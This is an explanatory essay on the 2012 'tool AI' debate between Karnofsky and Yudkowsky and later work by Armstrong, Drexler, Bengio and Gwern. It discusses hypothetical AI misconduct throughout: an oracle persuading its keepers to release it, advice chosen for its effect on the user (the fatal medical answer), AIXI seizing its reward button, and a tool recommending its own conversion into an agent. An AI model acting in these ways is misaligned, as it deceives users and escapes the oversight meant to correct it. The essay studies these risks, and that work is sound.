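# Holden Karnofsky's 2012 "tool AI" objection to the Singularity Institute

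## What did Karnofsky argue, and what did he mean by a tool?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the "tool AI" objection in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a long post on the discussion site Less Wrong. The objection concerns which kind of advanced artificial intelligence people should expect and which kind they should try to build. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Karnofsky complained that it had planned only for agents, machines that act in the world in pursuit of a goal. He thought it had overlooked a safer kind of machine, a tool that works out the best course of action and shows it to a person.

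GiveWell studies charities on behalf of donors, who had repeatedly asked for its view of the institute. In GiveWell's blog post *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong place to give. He then interviewed its staff (Karnofsky 2011). They told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year, and they named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a donor persuaded by their ideas. Karnofsky replied that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind. They spoke by phone on 10 May 2011 and exchanged emails for the next six weeks. The idea of the tool developed during that exchange, which they agreed to make public (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

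### The institute's case and two of the objections

The Singularity Institute started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 conjecture that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would keep improving it and soon become far more intelligent than people. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an "intelligence explosion".

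Karnofsky restated the institute's case as a series of steps. There is some chance that somebody will build an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, within 20 to 100 years. By AGI he meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, a higher bar than the now common definition of matching or exceeding people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The AGI will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and will act to make that number as high as possible. Its intelligence will let it reshape the world to that end, and people will be unable to stop it. But the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, so unless the programmers take great care, the machine will in effect wipe humanity out. Somebody must therefore work out how to write a utility function that fits what humans want before the first AGI arrives. The institute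 called an AGI with such goals "Friendly", a usage that goes back to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's leading researcher.

In the first of his three main objections, Karnofsky supposed that the institute builds an AGI, has an apparently airtight argument that its utility function is Friendly, and gets 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving schemes secure and still make mistakes in the proofs, or in the definitions of security that the proofs rely on, and nobody would have decades to correct an AGI. In his third objection, he gave a probability of over 90% that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant, because specialised programs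 might first transform the world, or people's ability to prepare for AGI. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the first figure, and both are best read as measures of his conviction. The post also criticised the institute as an organisation, citing among other things a theft of $118,803 in a year when its budget was $541,080. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later grants instead of giving it to the institute.

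Karnofsky argues in Objection 1 that even the best theory of Friendliness anyone can hope for would leave a 90% chance of disaster. In Objection 2, he proposes what people should do instead.

### Google Maps and the two instruction sets

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. As he understood it, the program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another, or close the program. The program plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no reason to trick him.

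From this he drew two short sets of instructions, which differ only at the end. The tool's set runs:

1. From an existing body of data D, calculate the action A that would maximise a parameter P.
2. Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also give high values of P.

The agent's set has the same first step. Its second step is to execute A.

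Suppose a driver wants to cross a city. D is the road map and the traffic reports, each candidate for A is a route, and P can be negative journey time, so that the quickest route scores highest. Three routes come out at 25, 28 and 40 minutes. The tool shows the driver the 25-minute route on a screen, with the 28-minute one as an alternative, while the agent steers the car down the 25-minute route itself. Now suppose that a street market has closed a road on the quickest route and that D does not include the closure. Step 1 gives the same wrong answer in both programs. A driver using the tool may know about the market and choose the 28-minute route, but the agent drives towards the closed road. The tool is safer because there is a pause between calculation and action, and because the driver understands the display well enough to use that pause.

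Karnofsky argued that a tool is not an agent, even though its instructions also contain the word "maximise". The tool works out which action would maximise P and displays the result, but neither step, nor the two together, amounts to an instruction to maximise P. He granted that one could fit a utility function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but said that no single quantity drives the program. He wrote that describing such a program as wanting something is "a category error", and so he saw no reason to expect its report to be deceptive.

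The argument depends heavily on the second step. The inference holds if the program fills the screen according to a fixed rule, but it is much less secure if the program has to choose among possible explanations by predicting how each would affect the reader. Yudkowsky (2012) challenged Karnofsky on this point a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, using the term "non-self-modifying planning Oracle".

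### How a tool differs from an oracle

People who worried about AGI had already considered oracles, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined as AIs whose only action in the world is to answer questions. Karnofsky's tool is an oracle by that definition, and in 2011 he had told Tallinn that he thought of it as one. By 2012 he was insisting that the two were different, because he thought the institute and its allies were picturing something beyond what the definition said.

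One picture was of a hostile machine in a box. Its utility function does not fit human interests, and its keepers hope to force useful answers out of it. Yudkowsky objected in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that human beings are not secure systems, so a superintelligence able to talk to its keepers could persuade them to let it out. The other picture was of an oracle that wants to be helpful because its designers gave it a utility function that counts a good answer as success. Karnofsky thought that writing such a function was likely to be as hard as writing a Friendly one.

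Karnofsky argued that a tool has no motivations, so it does not need to be confined or made benevolent. It could still misinterpret a question, or score the options badly and rank the wrong one first, but he saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone intentionally. This distinction matters in practice because deception, unlike ordinary errors, might become harder to find when someone is looking for it.

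In the 2011 exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn called the machine Karnofsky had in mind "Google Maps AGI". Karnofsky sketched it in a few lines of code, which Yudkowsky later criticised in detail. The central function turned data into predictions about the outcome of any proposed action. He imagined that people would come to understand how humans make predictions, write the method down, and run it on better hardware with more data. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in this way, practically overnight and without rewriting any of their own code. Tallinn worried first about the calculation itself, because a powerful enough machine might turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. Karnofsky answered that a person can think through the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a program modelled on human prediction should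 be different.

Tallinn also pointed out that someone could turn such a machine into an agent just by attaching a simple "master" program that keeps asking for the best next action and carries out each reply. In his example, the program asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that attaching such a program would probably be easy, though he had earlier said that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

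Karnofsky called even a tool AI "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried most about someone using it to take over the world. A tool offers no protection against a malicious user, so his claim that tools are safer than agents applies only to a particular kind of accident, in which a machine pursues a goal that its makers got wrong.

### Why he expected tools

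Objection 2 matters more if AGI is likely to be a tool. Karnofsky thought tools should be the "default picture of how AGI will work", and he had two reasons.

One of Karnofsky's grounds was that practically every program he knew of could run as a tool and usually did. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. His other ground was an intuition, in which he said he was not highly confident, that acting intelligently means considering several possible actions and scoring each before executing any of them. If a programmer can separate those steps in the code, they can leave out the execution and have the program display the results instead.

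He then challenged the institute, whose plan needs an AGI with a utility function that people can deliberately design, to say what kind of AGI would allow that but not let its makers replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to communicate. Some routes to AGI do rule out a tool mode, such as a copy of a human brain that runs as a black box, but most of those also rule out a designed utility function. This is a strong argument against the institute of 2012, because it shows that the institute's own hopes require the kind of legible program that makes a tool possible, though it does not show that AGI will be legible. Karnofsky and Tallinn had touched on the alternative in their emails, a machine that learns by trial and error. Karnofsky thought this feasible for chess, whose rules people fully understand, but hard to imagine for AGI, because the learner would seem to need a perfect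 simulation of the real world to practise in. He therefore expected people to write the crucial algorithm themselves, which was part of why he was confident that programmers could separate calculating from acting.

### Three replies he expected

By 2012 he had argued about tools with many of the institute's supporters, and Karnofsky answered in advance the three responses he heard most.

Some people argued that AGI would almost certainly come from a program that rewrites its own source code, and that this process would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky disagreed with both claims. He said that self-improving algorithms sounded powerful but had led to few "explosions" so far. He also thought a tool could take part in a cycle of self-improvement that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produces a new tool. And he argued that software able to improve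 itself in the relevant way would probably already be an AGI, so its owners could use it as a tool before they let it rewrite anything. Tallinn had disputed this last point in 2011. He thought early versions of an AGI would be valuable as programmers on their own project, much as developers use a compiler to compile itself, and that a non-human mind would find many easy improvements that evolution had missed. Karnofsky answered that evolution had refined human prediction through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which no program could quickly repeat, and the two were left with different intuitions.

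Others objected that scoring the options well requires fresh data, and that gathering data is itself an action, possibly a dangerous one. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set D as fixed. It might have a short list of safe, predetermined ways to collect more, and if it needed anything else, it could display what it proposed to collect and why. With experience, people could let it skip the review of some proposals, one domain at a time. But a program that gathers data without review is executing actions, so in that domain it is an agent by Karnofsky's own definition. He could accept this, because his concern was that testing should come before autonomy, but it makes the difference between tool and agent a matter of degree, and a system can move gradually from one to the other.

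The remaining response was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky used this point mainly to criticize the institute, rather than to defend tools. He argued that it is conventional wisdom not to let a computer act in the world until you are very sure it will help and not harm. A programmer who ignores that advice out of greed is very unlikely to slow the project down to add a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible precaution is security that stops people from launching unsafe agents. If he is right, the race for power makes the institute's theory useless. But the competitive pressure to build agents remains, and nothing in his reply suggests that tools would win.

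### The charge of neglect

Karnofsky wrote that it bothered him that the institute had published practically nothing on why an AGI could work only as an agent, and seemed simply to assume it. He had read the papers its supporters recommended, and one of them, by Steve Omohundro, included this assumption in its definition of AI, under which a system counts as an artificial intelligence only if it has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world.

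*Dreams of Friendliness* was the closest discussion of the tool idea that Karnofsky found, and it addresses the idea more directly than he allowed. In it, Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. He replies that the AI must still decide how to think, which information to acquire and which of countless possible answers to pick out, and that a process powerful enough to do this well is a form of goal-seeking, whatever one calls it. Karnofsky found the passage vague and objected that it ignored ordinary software, which optimises all the time and still runs as a tool. His criticism is fair, but the passage shows that the institute had met the idea and given a reason, if a compressed one, for rejecting it. But Tallinn, a major donor who had thought hard about the subject, thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he "hadn't even considered" when Karnofsky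 first described a machine that predicts and reports without improving itself.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of the post, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He placed the tool argument among the incorrect ones, conceding only that the institute owed its critics a clear answer. Karnofsky counted the comment significantly in the institute's favour.

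### Five claims in one objection

Objection 2 contains several claims, and some could be true even if others are false. For example, tools might be safer than agents, but agents might still outcompete them. Tools might also become common and still mislead their users.

- A tool is much safer than an agent, including an agent built with the best theory of Friendliness that people can reasonably hope for.
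- Tools are the default form of AGI, because software normally works that way and because calculation can be separated from execution.
- A tool's report gives no reason to expect deception, since the program has no goal that a deception would serve.
- A tool-AGI could help people design safe agents. This was the hopeful part of the argument: people could inspect the tool's reasoning, test a proposed utility function before any agent ran on it, and perhaps get so much help that all earlier work on Friendliness became moot.
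- The Singularity Institute neglected all this. By encouraging work on agents, Karnofsky added, it was more likely to raise the risk of human extinction than to lower it, if it had any effect at all.

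## Would an AI that only gives advice be safe?

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, published on 12 June 2012, addresses only Karnofsky's tool argument and makes four points. One is about safety. Yudkowsky argued that a program that only makes plans has hidden dangers, which become apparent when someone tries to describe it mathematically. The other three points are about the Singularity Institute. He argued that a safe tool would need nearly the same team and insights as a safe agent, because the two programs would look more alike inside than outside. He denied that the institute had been negligent, since hardly anyone had found the tool idea obvious. He also argued that choosing between designs is work for full-time specialists, who can look at an equation and see what a program built on it would do.

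Eliezer Yudkowsky, replying for the institute, had a fair defense against the charge that it had neglected tool AI. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not proposed tools as the answer, and the leading textbook spent three and a half pages on the risks of AI without mentioning the idea. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought the obvious answer was to merge people with machines. Still, a charity devoted to AI risk ought to discuss an idea that a general textbook can leave out.

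Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that ordinary software advises people and leaves them to act. He thought people notice the programs that interact with them and overlook the rest. A computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, and a car adjusts its own fuel mixture and stability control. Factory robots move their own arms instead of suggesting movements to a worker, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. These examples seriously weaken the claim that tools are the default. They are weaker evidence about safety, because each program does a narrow job that engineers have tested, and Karnofsky did not object to autonomy after testing.

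### What the pseudocode leaves out

Karnofsky had sketched his machine for Tallinn as a short program. In words, it runs:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. For each possible action, predict the outcome from a fixed body of data.
3. Score the outcome with the utility function, and keep the action if it beats the best so far.
4. When no actions remain, report the winner.

Karnofsky explained that in the first step the AI would understand a speaker as well as a person does, and that in the last it would break its recommended action into parts and show what each part would lead to.

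Yudkowsky called four components of the program "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they would work. They are a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way of finding good plans without trying them all, and a way of explaining the result.

The search cannot run as Karnofsky wrote it. A plan of 20 steps with ten choices at each step has 10^20 versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,000 years. Google Maps does not try every route either. A route planner can use a method such as A* search, which estimates the distance left and explores promising roads first. For most problems, nobody has a good estimate like this. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution but there is no easy way to tell how many moves remain. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some position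 needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms.

A tool that improved on their work would have to do original research and write its own code. This also counts against Karnofsky's hope of copying the human method of prediction onto faster hardware, since the unaided human method does not solve the cube in 20 moves. The plan the tool displayed would depend partly on which plans its search could easily reach, as well as on what the user wanted.

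Yudkowsky gave examples of advice that would be hard to explain or check. If a player asks why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has scored by formula. If a planning Oracle gives a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot work out for themselves that the protein will fold as the Oracle predicts. A laboratory could make and test the protein, which is the kind of trial Karnofsky favoured, but many plans have no small and harmless version to try first.

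The natural fix is to require the user to understand the plan. The program must then choose among explanations by predicting how each will affect the user, and Yudkowsky borrowed a case from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die, unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Rewarding the program for good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs would encourage it to tell useful falsehoods, and rewarding it for the user's happiness would encourage it to persuade people to take drugs.

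All of these failures can happen only if the program chooses its words for their effects. Karnofsky argued that the display could follow a fixed rule, and he tried to make that argument precise in the comments.

### Printing a policy from AIXI

Karnofsky's test case was AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had defined mathematically. AIXI receives a stream of sense data, part of which is a reward signal. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count more. It uses the weighted programs to predict what data each course of action would bring, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could carry out the full calculation. Yudkowsky had praised the definition for being exact enough to criticise, and Hutter had accepted,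 after talking to the institute's staff, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button.

Karnofsky asked what would happen if somebody found a practical approximation and ran it as a tool. The program would compute the best policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and print it in readable form. It would also answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" It would use fixed algorithms with no utility function to print the policy and answer questions, and it would have no code for carrying out the policy. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and put the policy into practice by other means. After enough successful rounds, they could automate more. Karnofsky thought this was better than perfecting a theory of Friendliness before any AGI existed, because people could learn from experiments.

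The first difficulty Yudkowsky raised was that AIXI can have goals only about its sense data. A designer can rewrite its equation to reward any pattern in the input, such as a message that patients have recovered, but not the recovery itself. He gave a toy version of the problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which small patterns called gliders move across it. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a program that would pursue gliders while still being free to find its own description of the grid. One commenter sketched solutions for designers who know the grid's rules, but had none for designers who know only what gliders look like, since the AI can tamper with appearances.

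AIXI's model of the world is also unreadable. The programs inside it might describe the universe in terms of atoms, quantum fields or something no person has thought of, and the final prediction blends many of them. Another commenter thought this problem was exaggerated, because people could sample the futures that AIXI predicts. If its data included Wikipedia, they could read likely future versions of it. That would reveal a war or a plague, though perhaps not harms that its editors wouldn't notice.

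Asking the tool about an action's effects would be a problem even if its model were readable. Any action has countless effects, and a useful answer must leave out nearly all of them. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that does not know that people value music may not mention the loss, and a list of every effect would be too long to read. Karnofsky's fixed question-answering rule therefore requires some of the knowledge of human values that the tool was supposed to do without.

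Karnofsky replied that he had used AIXI only for clarity, and that programmers overcome such problems all the time. He gave the example of Google Maps, which works from limited inputs and calculates in a way he could not follow, but displays routes so that he can understand and use its predictions. He asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky answered that AI does not come from extending ordinary programs. He pointed to the program that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he challenged anyone to find out why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for finding that out, and asked for cases in which inspecting and adjusting a program had failed and proof in advance had been necessary. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software.

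Another commenter gave the best answer to Karnofsky's question, pointing out that the designers of Google Maps could write its display by hand because they knew that drivers need a line on a map. A general tool would have to work out for itself what to show about a vaccine, a tax reform or a new kind of engine, and would need some standard for judging whether a display is useful. Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might build a planning Oracle with a fixed translation that made its reasoning readable to people, without any part of the program modelling the reader, but he expected this to be at least hard.

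### Is a flawed tool still safer than a flawed agent?

Some readers complained that Yudkowsky had shown that tools can be dangerous without showing that they are no safer than agents. Logically, they were right. When a tool and an agent make the same mistake, only the tool's user has a chance to catch it, as with the closed road. The agent shares three of the four gaps in the pseudocode. The fourth, the explanation, is unique to the tool, but it makes the tool worse than the agent only if the message itself does harm, as in the medical case, or if people become less careful because they believe they are in control.

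Readers also objected that Yudkowsky had considered only extraordinarily powerful tools. They pointed out that Google Maps does no original research, and that automated theorem provers had already found new results without rewriting themselves. That is true, but Karnofsky had proposed tool AI as a form of AGI, so powerful tools were the relevant ones.

Yudkowsky left open whether a planning Oracle might be the best design, but insisted that judging this takes specialist skill. He disputed Karnofsky's 90% figure for disaster from a Friendly agent. He argued that human values are complicated but finite, so no one could know in advance that all the experts checking the design would miss something.

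Pausing to inspect an AI's advice before acting on it is more useful when the person can check more of it. Inspection helps a driver, who can check most of a route. A patient asked to approve a new protein can check almost nothing about it, so the approval step mostly adds delay.

### Advice scored as if somebody had taken it

If the program's score rises when clients follow its advice, it can raise its score by misleading them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed removing that incentive by changing what the score measures. Developers usually imagine scoring advice by the result of giving it, which depends on whether the client follows it. They could instead score it by the result it would have if the client followed it, so how likely the client is to follow it would no longer affect the score.

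In a hypothetical example, a plan is worth 10 if the client adopts it and 0 otherwise. Clients adopt it half the time if the program describes it honestly and 90% of the time if the program describes it misleadingly.

| Account of the plan | Chance of acceptance | Score for giving the advice | Score assuming adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
| Misleading | 90% | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |

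The misleading account wins 9 to 5 under the first score. The two accounts tie under the second, so the program gains nothing by manipulating the client under that score. Drexler added that an adviser could offer several options with their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the client to weigh them. It could do this without a complete utility function, by discarding any option that is no better than another on any count and worse on at least one.

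The rule solves the problem of the fatal medical answer. A prediction of certain death contains no treatment to adopt, so the program earns nothing from the patient's reaction to it. But the honest and misleading accounts in the table still get the same score, so something else, such as a separate test of accuracy, has to favour honesty. The rule also doesn't prevent bad plans. Suicide would still score well as a cheap way to end a disease, and Drexler acknowledged that avoiding such options depends on how well the system generates and assesses them.

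He was more worried about market competition. If developers compete for users, and users prefer appealing advice, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, just as the news stories that get the most attention are often false. Even if a developer makes sure the program's score doesn't reward manipulation, keeping whichever version customers like best can bring it back.

### The plan to become an agent

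A completely honest tool could also recommend that its users turn it into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2014) considered a user who asks for the best plan to achieve some goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else on the project. For almost any goal, then, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal directly. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could involve copying the software into another machine or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

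Armstrong uses "want" loosely in his title, since his argument needs only a program that ranks plans by how well they work. Tallinn had shown in 2011 that a person could easily attach a master program to a tool. Armstrong adds that the tool itself could rank attaching one as the best plan. Drexler's rule doesn't protect against this, because the plan's high score already assumes that somebody adopts it.

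In the comments, a critic replied that a tool told to do some finite task and stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. A defender of the argument answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan without the plan itself being limited. To rule out plans that create an agent, the designers would have to score plans for their wider impact, and nobody had worked out how to do that. The defender also admitted that the argument holds in a toy setting, and that how far it extends to real systems was a question for much longer work. The argument assumes a planner that considers its own software as a possible means to its goal, which a route finder does not do. A user can also refuse the plan, but refusing is hardest when the tool is so capable that its advice has usually been right, which is also the case where the argument is strongest.

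### Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky never specified his tool in enough detail to settle these disputes. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the fullest recent attempt to specify something like it. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. They held that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the means to act. Their design keeps the intelligence, tries to eliminate the goals, and limits the system's actions to giving probabilities.

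Bengio and his colleagues acknowledged that a Scientist AI resembles an oracle. It differs more from the 2012 tool. Karnofsky's program searches for the action that maximises some quantity, whereas a Scientist AI estimates how likely a statement is to be true, as Bengio confirmed in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Each question has one correct probability given the theories and the data, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for its effect. Karnofsky also expected people to write the crucial algorithm, but Bengio's system is a trained neural network, which could learn goals that nobody wrote. Leaving out the instruction to execute an action would not prevent that, so the design relies mostly on training for protection.

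Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worked this out formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system, the Predictor, is meant to learn from what people write without imitating them. The first stage therefore rewrites the training data to separate claims from facts. If someone posts that a bridge is unsafe, the data record that this person made the claim on a certain date. Whether the bridge is unsafe becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor learns to estimate its probability as one possible explanation of the post.

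Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the Predictor learns from a fixed body of data, and nobody rewards it or chooses between versions of it based on what happened after people saw its predictions. It can forecast the effects of its answers, but training does not reward it for causing them. When the Predictor is in use, separate code checks each answer and withholds it if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm by too much.

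These choices answer several of Yudkowsky's points. A probability leaves far less room for manipulation than a free-form explanation. Because the Predictor's statements are in ordinary language, a question can be about the patient's recovery rather than a pattern in the input, provided the language keeps its meaning in subjects where the data contain few established facts. Bengio and colleagues treat that as an assumption to be tested by experiment. For self-fulfilling predictions like the fatal medical answer, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI did not exist or had no influence. The problem of the grandmother's music collection remains, because somebody must still decide which harms to check for.

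The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers sort possible Predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented figures, if R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000. A small R is plausible because serious harm would take many coordinated wrong answers, which are unlikely to arise by luck, and a small C is plausible because training never rewards the harm. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the strength of the assurance depends on both. C would be larger if a goal-seeking process formed inside the network because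 it helped with prediction, and the researchers concede that they have not fully ruled this out.

The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a user could build such an agent with the equivalent of Tallinn's master program. They propose having a Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, backed by regulation.

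Much of the system has been designed but not built. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. In June 2025, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, with $40 million from philanthropists to build the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the theory's assumptions, and the organisation's research list contains papers but no released Scientist AI model. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The products will initially monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that look too dangerous.

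## Would agents outcompete tools?

Karnofsky expected AGI to arrive as a tool because ordinary software already worked as one. If agents are more useful, developers have a reason to build them instead. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents are worth more to their users and also learn better, so the best agent will probably be more intelligent than the best tool.

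Gwern mainly has in mind agents trained by reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a program learns from a fixed set of examples with the right answers attached, such as labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, it tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. It must sometimes try actions that look second-best, because one of them may turn out to be better. The aim is usually to maximise the total reward over a series of actions, so an action can be worth taking because it makes higher rewards possible later.

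YouTube made this change when it went from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to using REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer has a 60% chance of watching video A and then leaves, and a 50% chance of watching video B and then watches two more. A program that predicts the next view recommends A. A program rewarded for the number of videos watched recommends B, because the expected number is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for B and only 0.6 for A. According to Gwern, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The example supports Gwern's claim that agents are more profitable, but it is troubling for anyone who hopes they will be profitable safely, because the extra value came from influencing the viewer.

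### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern argued that people mostly want results and that advice is a substitute for them. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at their destination, preferably without driving. A tool leaves the last step to a person, and that step takes up more of the total time as the software gets faster.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the effect. If one part of a process takes a share p of the time, and that part becomes s times faster, then

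overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the software and the person each take half the time, infinitely fast software only doubles the speed. If the person takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold speed-up. Removing a person who takes a tenth of the time gains little at first, since 1/0.9 is an increase in output of about 11%. But the gain grows as the software improves. Take a decision on which the software spends 90 seconds and the person 10:

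| Speed of the software | Time with the person | Time without the person | Speed-up from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 100 seconds | 90 seconds | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 seconds | 9 seconds | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 12 times |

Gwern cites high-frequency trading as an industry that has reached the end of this table. Firms cannot stay profitable with many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, as one did at Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone understands the fault.

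In chess, keeping a person involved eventually made play less accurate. In "advanced chess", a human and a program team up. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker human players did well by letting the program play and choosing among its suggestions. The human check was useful for about a decade, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. Chess is an unusually clear case, however, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A person choosing between two plans for a city may contribute something no program can, namely which outcome the residents prefer.

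Gwern even doubted that Google Maps is a tool. Drivers follow its routes, which changes the traffic, and their phones report the result. Google presumably tests variations on users and keeps those that increase usage. Gwern therefore called it a "secret agent", with a reward that nobody can see. This stretches the word "agent", since the company does much of the selecting, rather than the route finder. But the argument describes the same pressure that Drexler worried would affect advice in a competitive market.

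Gwern acknowledged that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, and claimed only that there would always be pressure to use them. Karnofsky implicitly conceded that this pressure exists when he called for security against unsafe agents.

### Learning by choosing what to learn from

The other half of Gwern's case is that a system learns more from the same effort when it can choose its data, computations and experiments. This would hold even if nobody were in a hurry. The clearest illustration is active learning, in which a program picks the examples for people to label.

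In a simple example, a program must find a hidden threshold on a line from 0 to 1, where every point below the threshold is labeled "no" and every point above it "yes". If the program receives labels for random points, it needs about 100 before the nearest ones typically lie within 1% of the threshold. If it chooses the points, it can request the label of the midpoint, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Each label halves the interval, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128 of the line, which is less than 1%. For an error of 0.1%, the program needs about 1,000 random labels or 10 chosen ones. In general, for an error ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to 1/ε with random points and to log(1/ε) with chosen points.

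This is a toy problem with no noise, and practical gains are often smaller. Gwern cites gains of 50% or more from adaptive experiments over simple designs. Karnofsky's tool could also get some of this benefit by displaying the seven points to be labelled and waiting for approval. Asking permission is practical when a system needs a few answers that each take a lot of effort to obtain, but not when it needs millions of easy ones.

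AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which by Gwern's account brought it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, with victory as the reward. Self-play took it into positions that the human games did not contain. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a program trained only to imitate them has no examples of how to respond to those mistakes. Go programs trained this way had trouble with "ladders", a sequence so bad for one side that good players hardly ever play it out.

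But a finished Go program can still run as a tool, printing a recommended move and its estimated chance of winning for a person to consider. AlphaGo is therefore strong evidence that trial and error trains systems well, but it is no evidence that a system must act for itself once trained. Training does create a problem for Karnofsky, as it does for Bengio's design, because a trained system may have acquired goals that nobody wrote into it.

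Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent always does at least as well as the best tool. An agent can match a tool by only communicating, and it does better where other actions help. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for its exploration to improve its results.

The proof is sound but establishes very little. It shows that an agent is "at least as good" as a tool, which leaves open that they are equally good, and Gwern concedes that someone could accept the proof and think the two equally intelligent. The proof is also only about performance. An agent that can restrict itself to talking may not do so when its owner would want it to, and Karnofsky was willing to give up some performance to avoid that risk.

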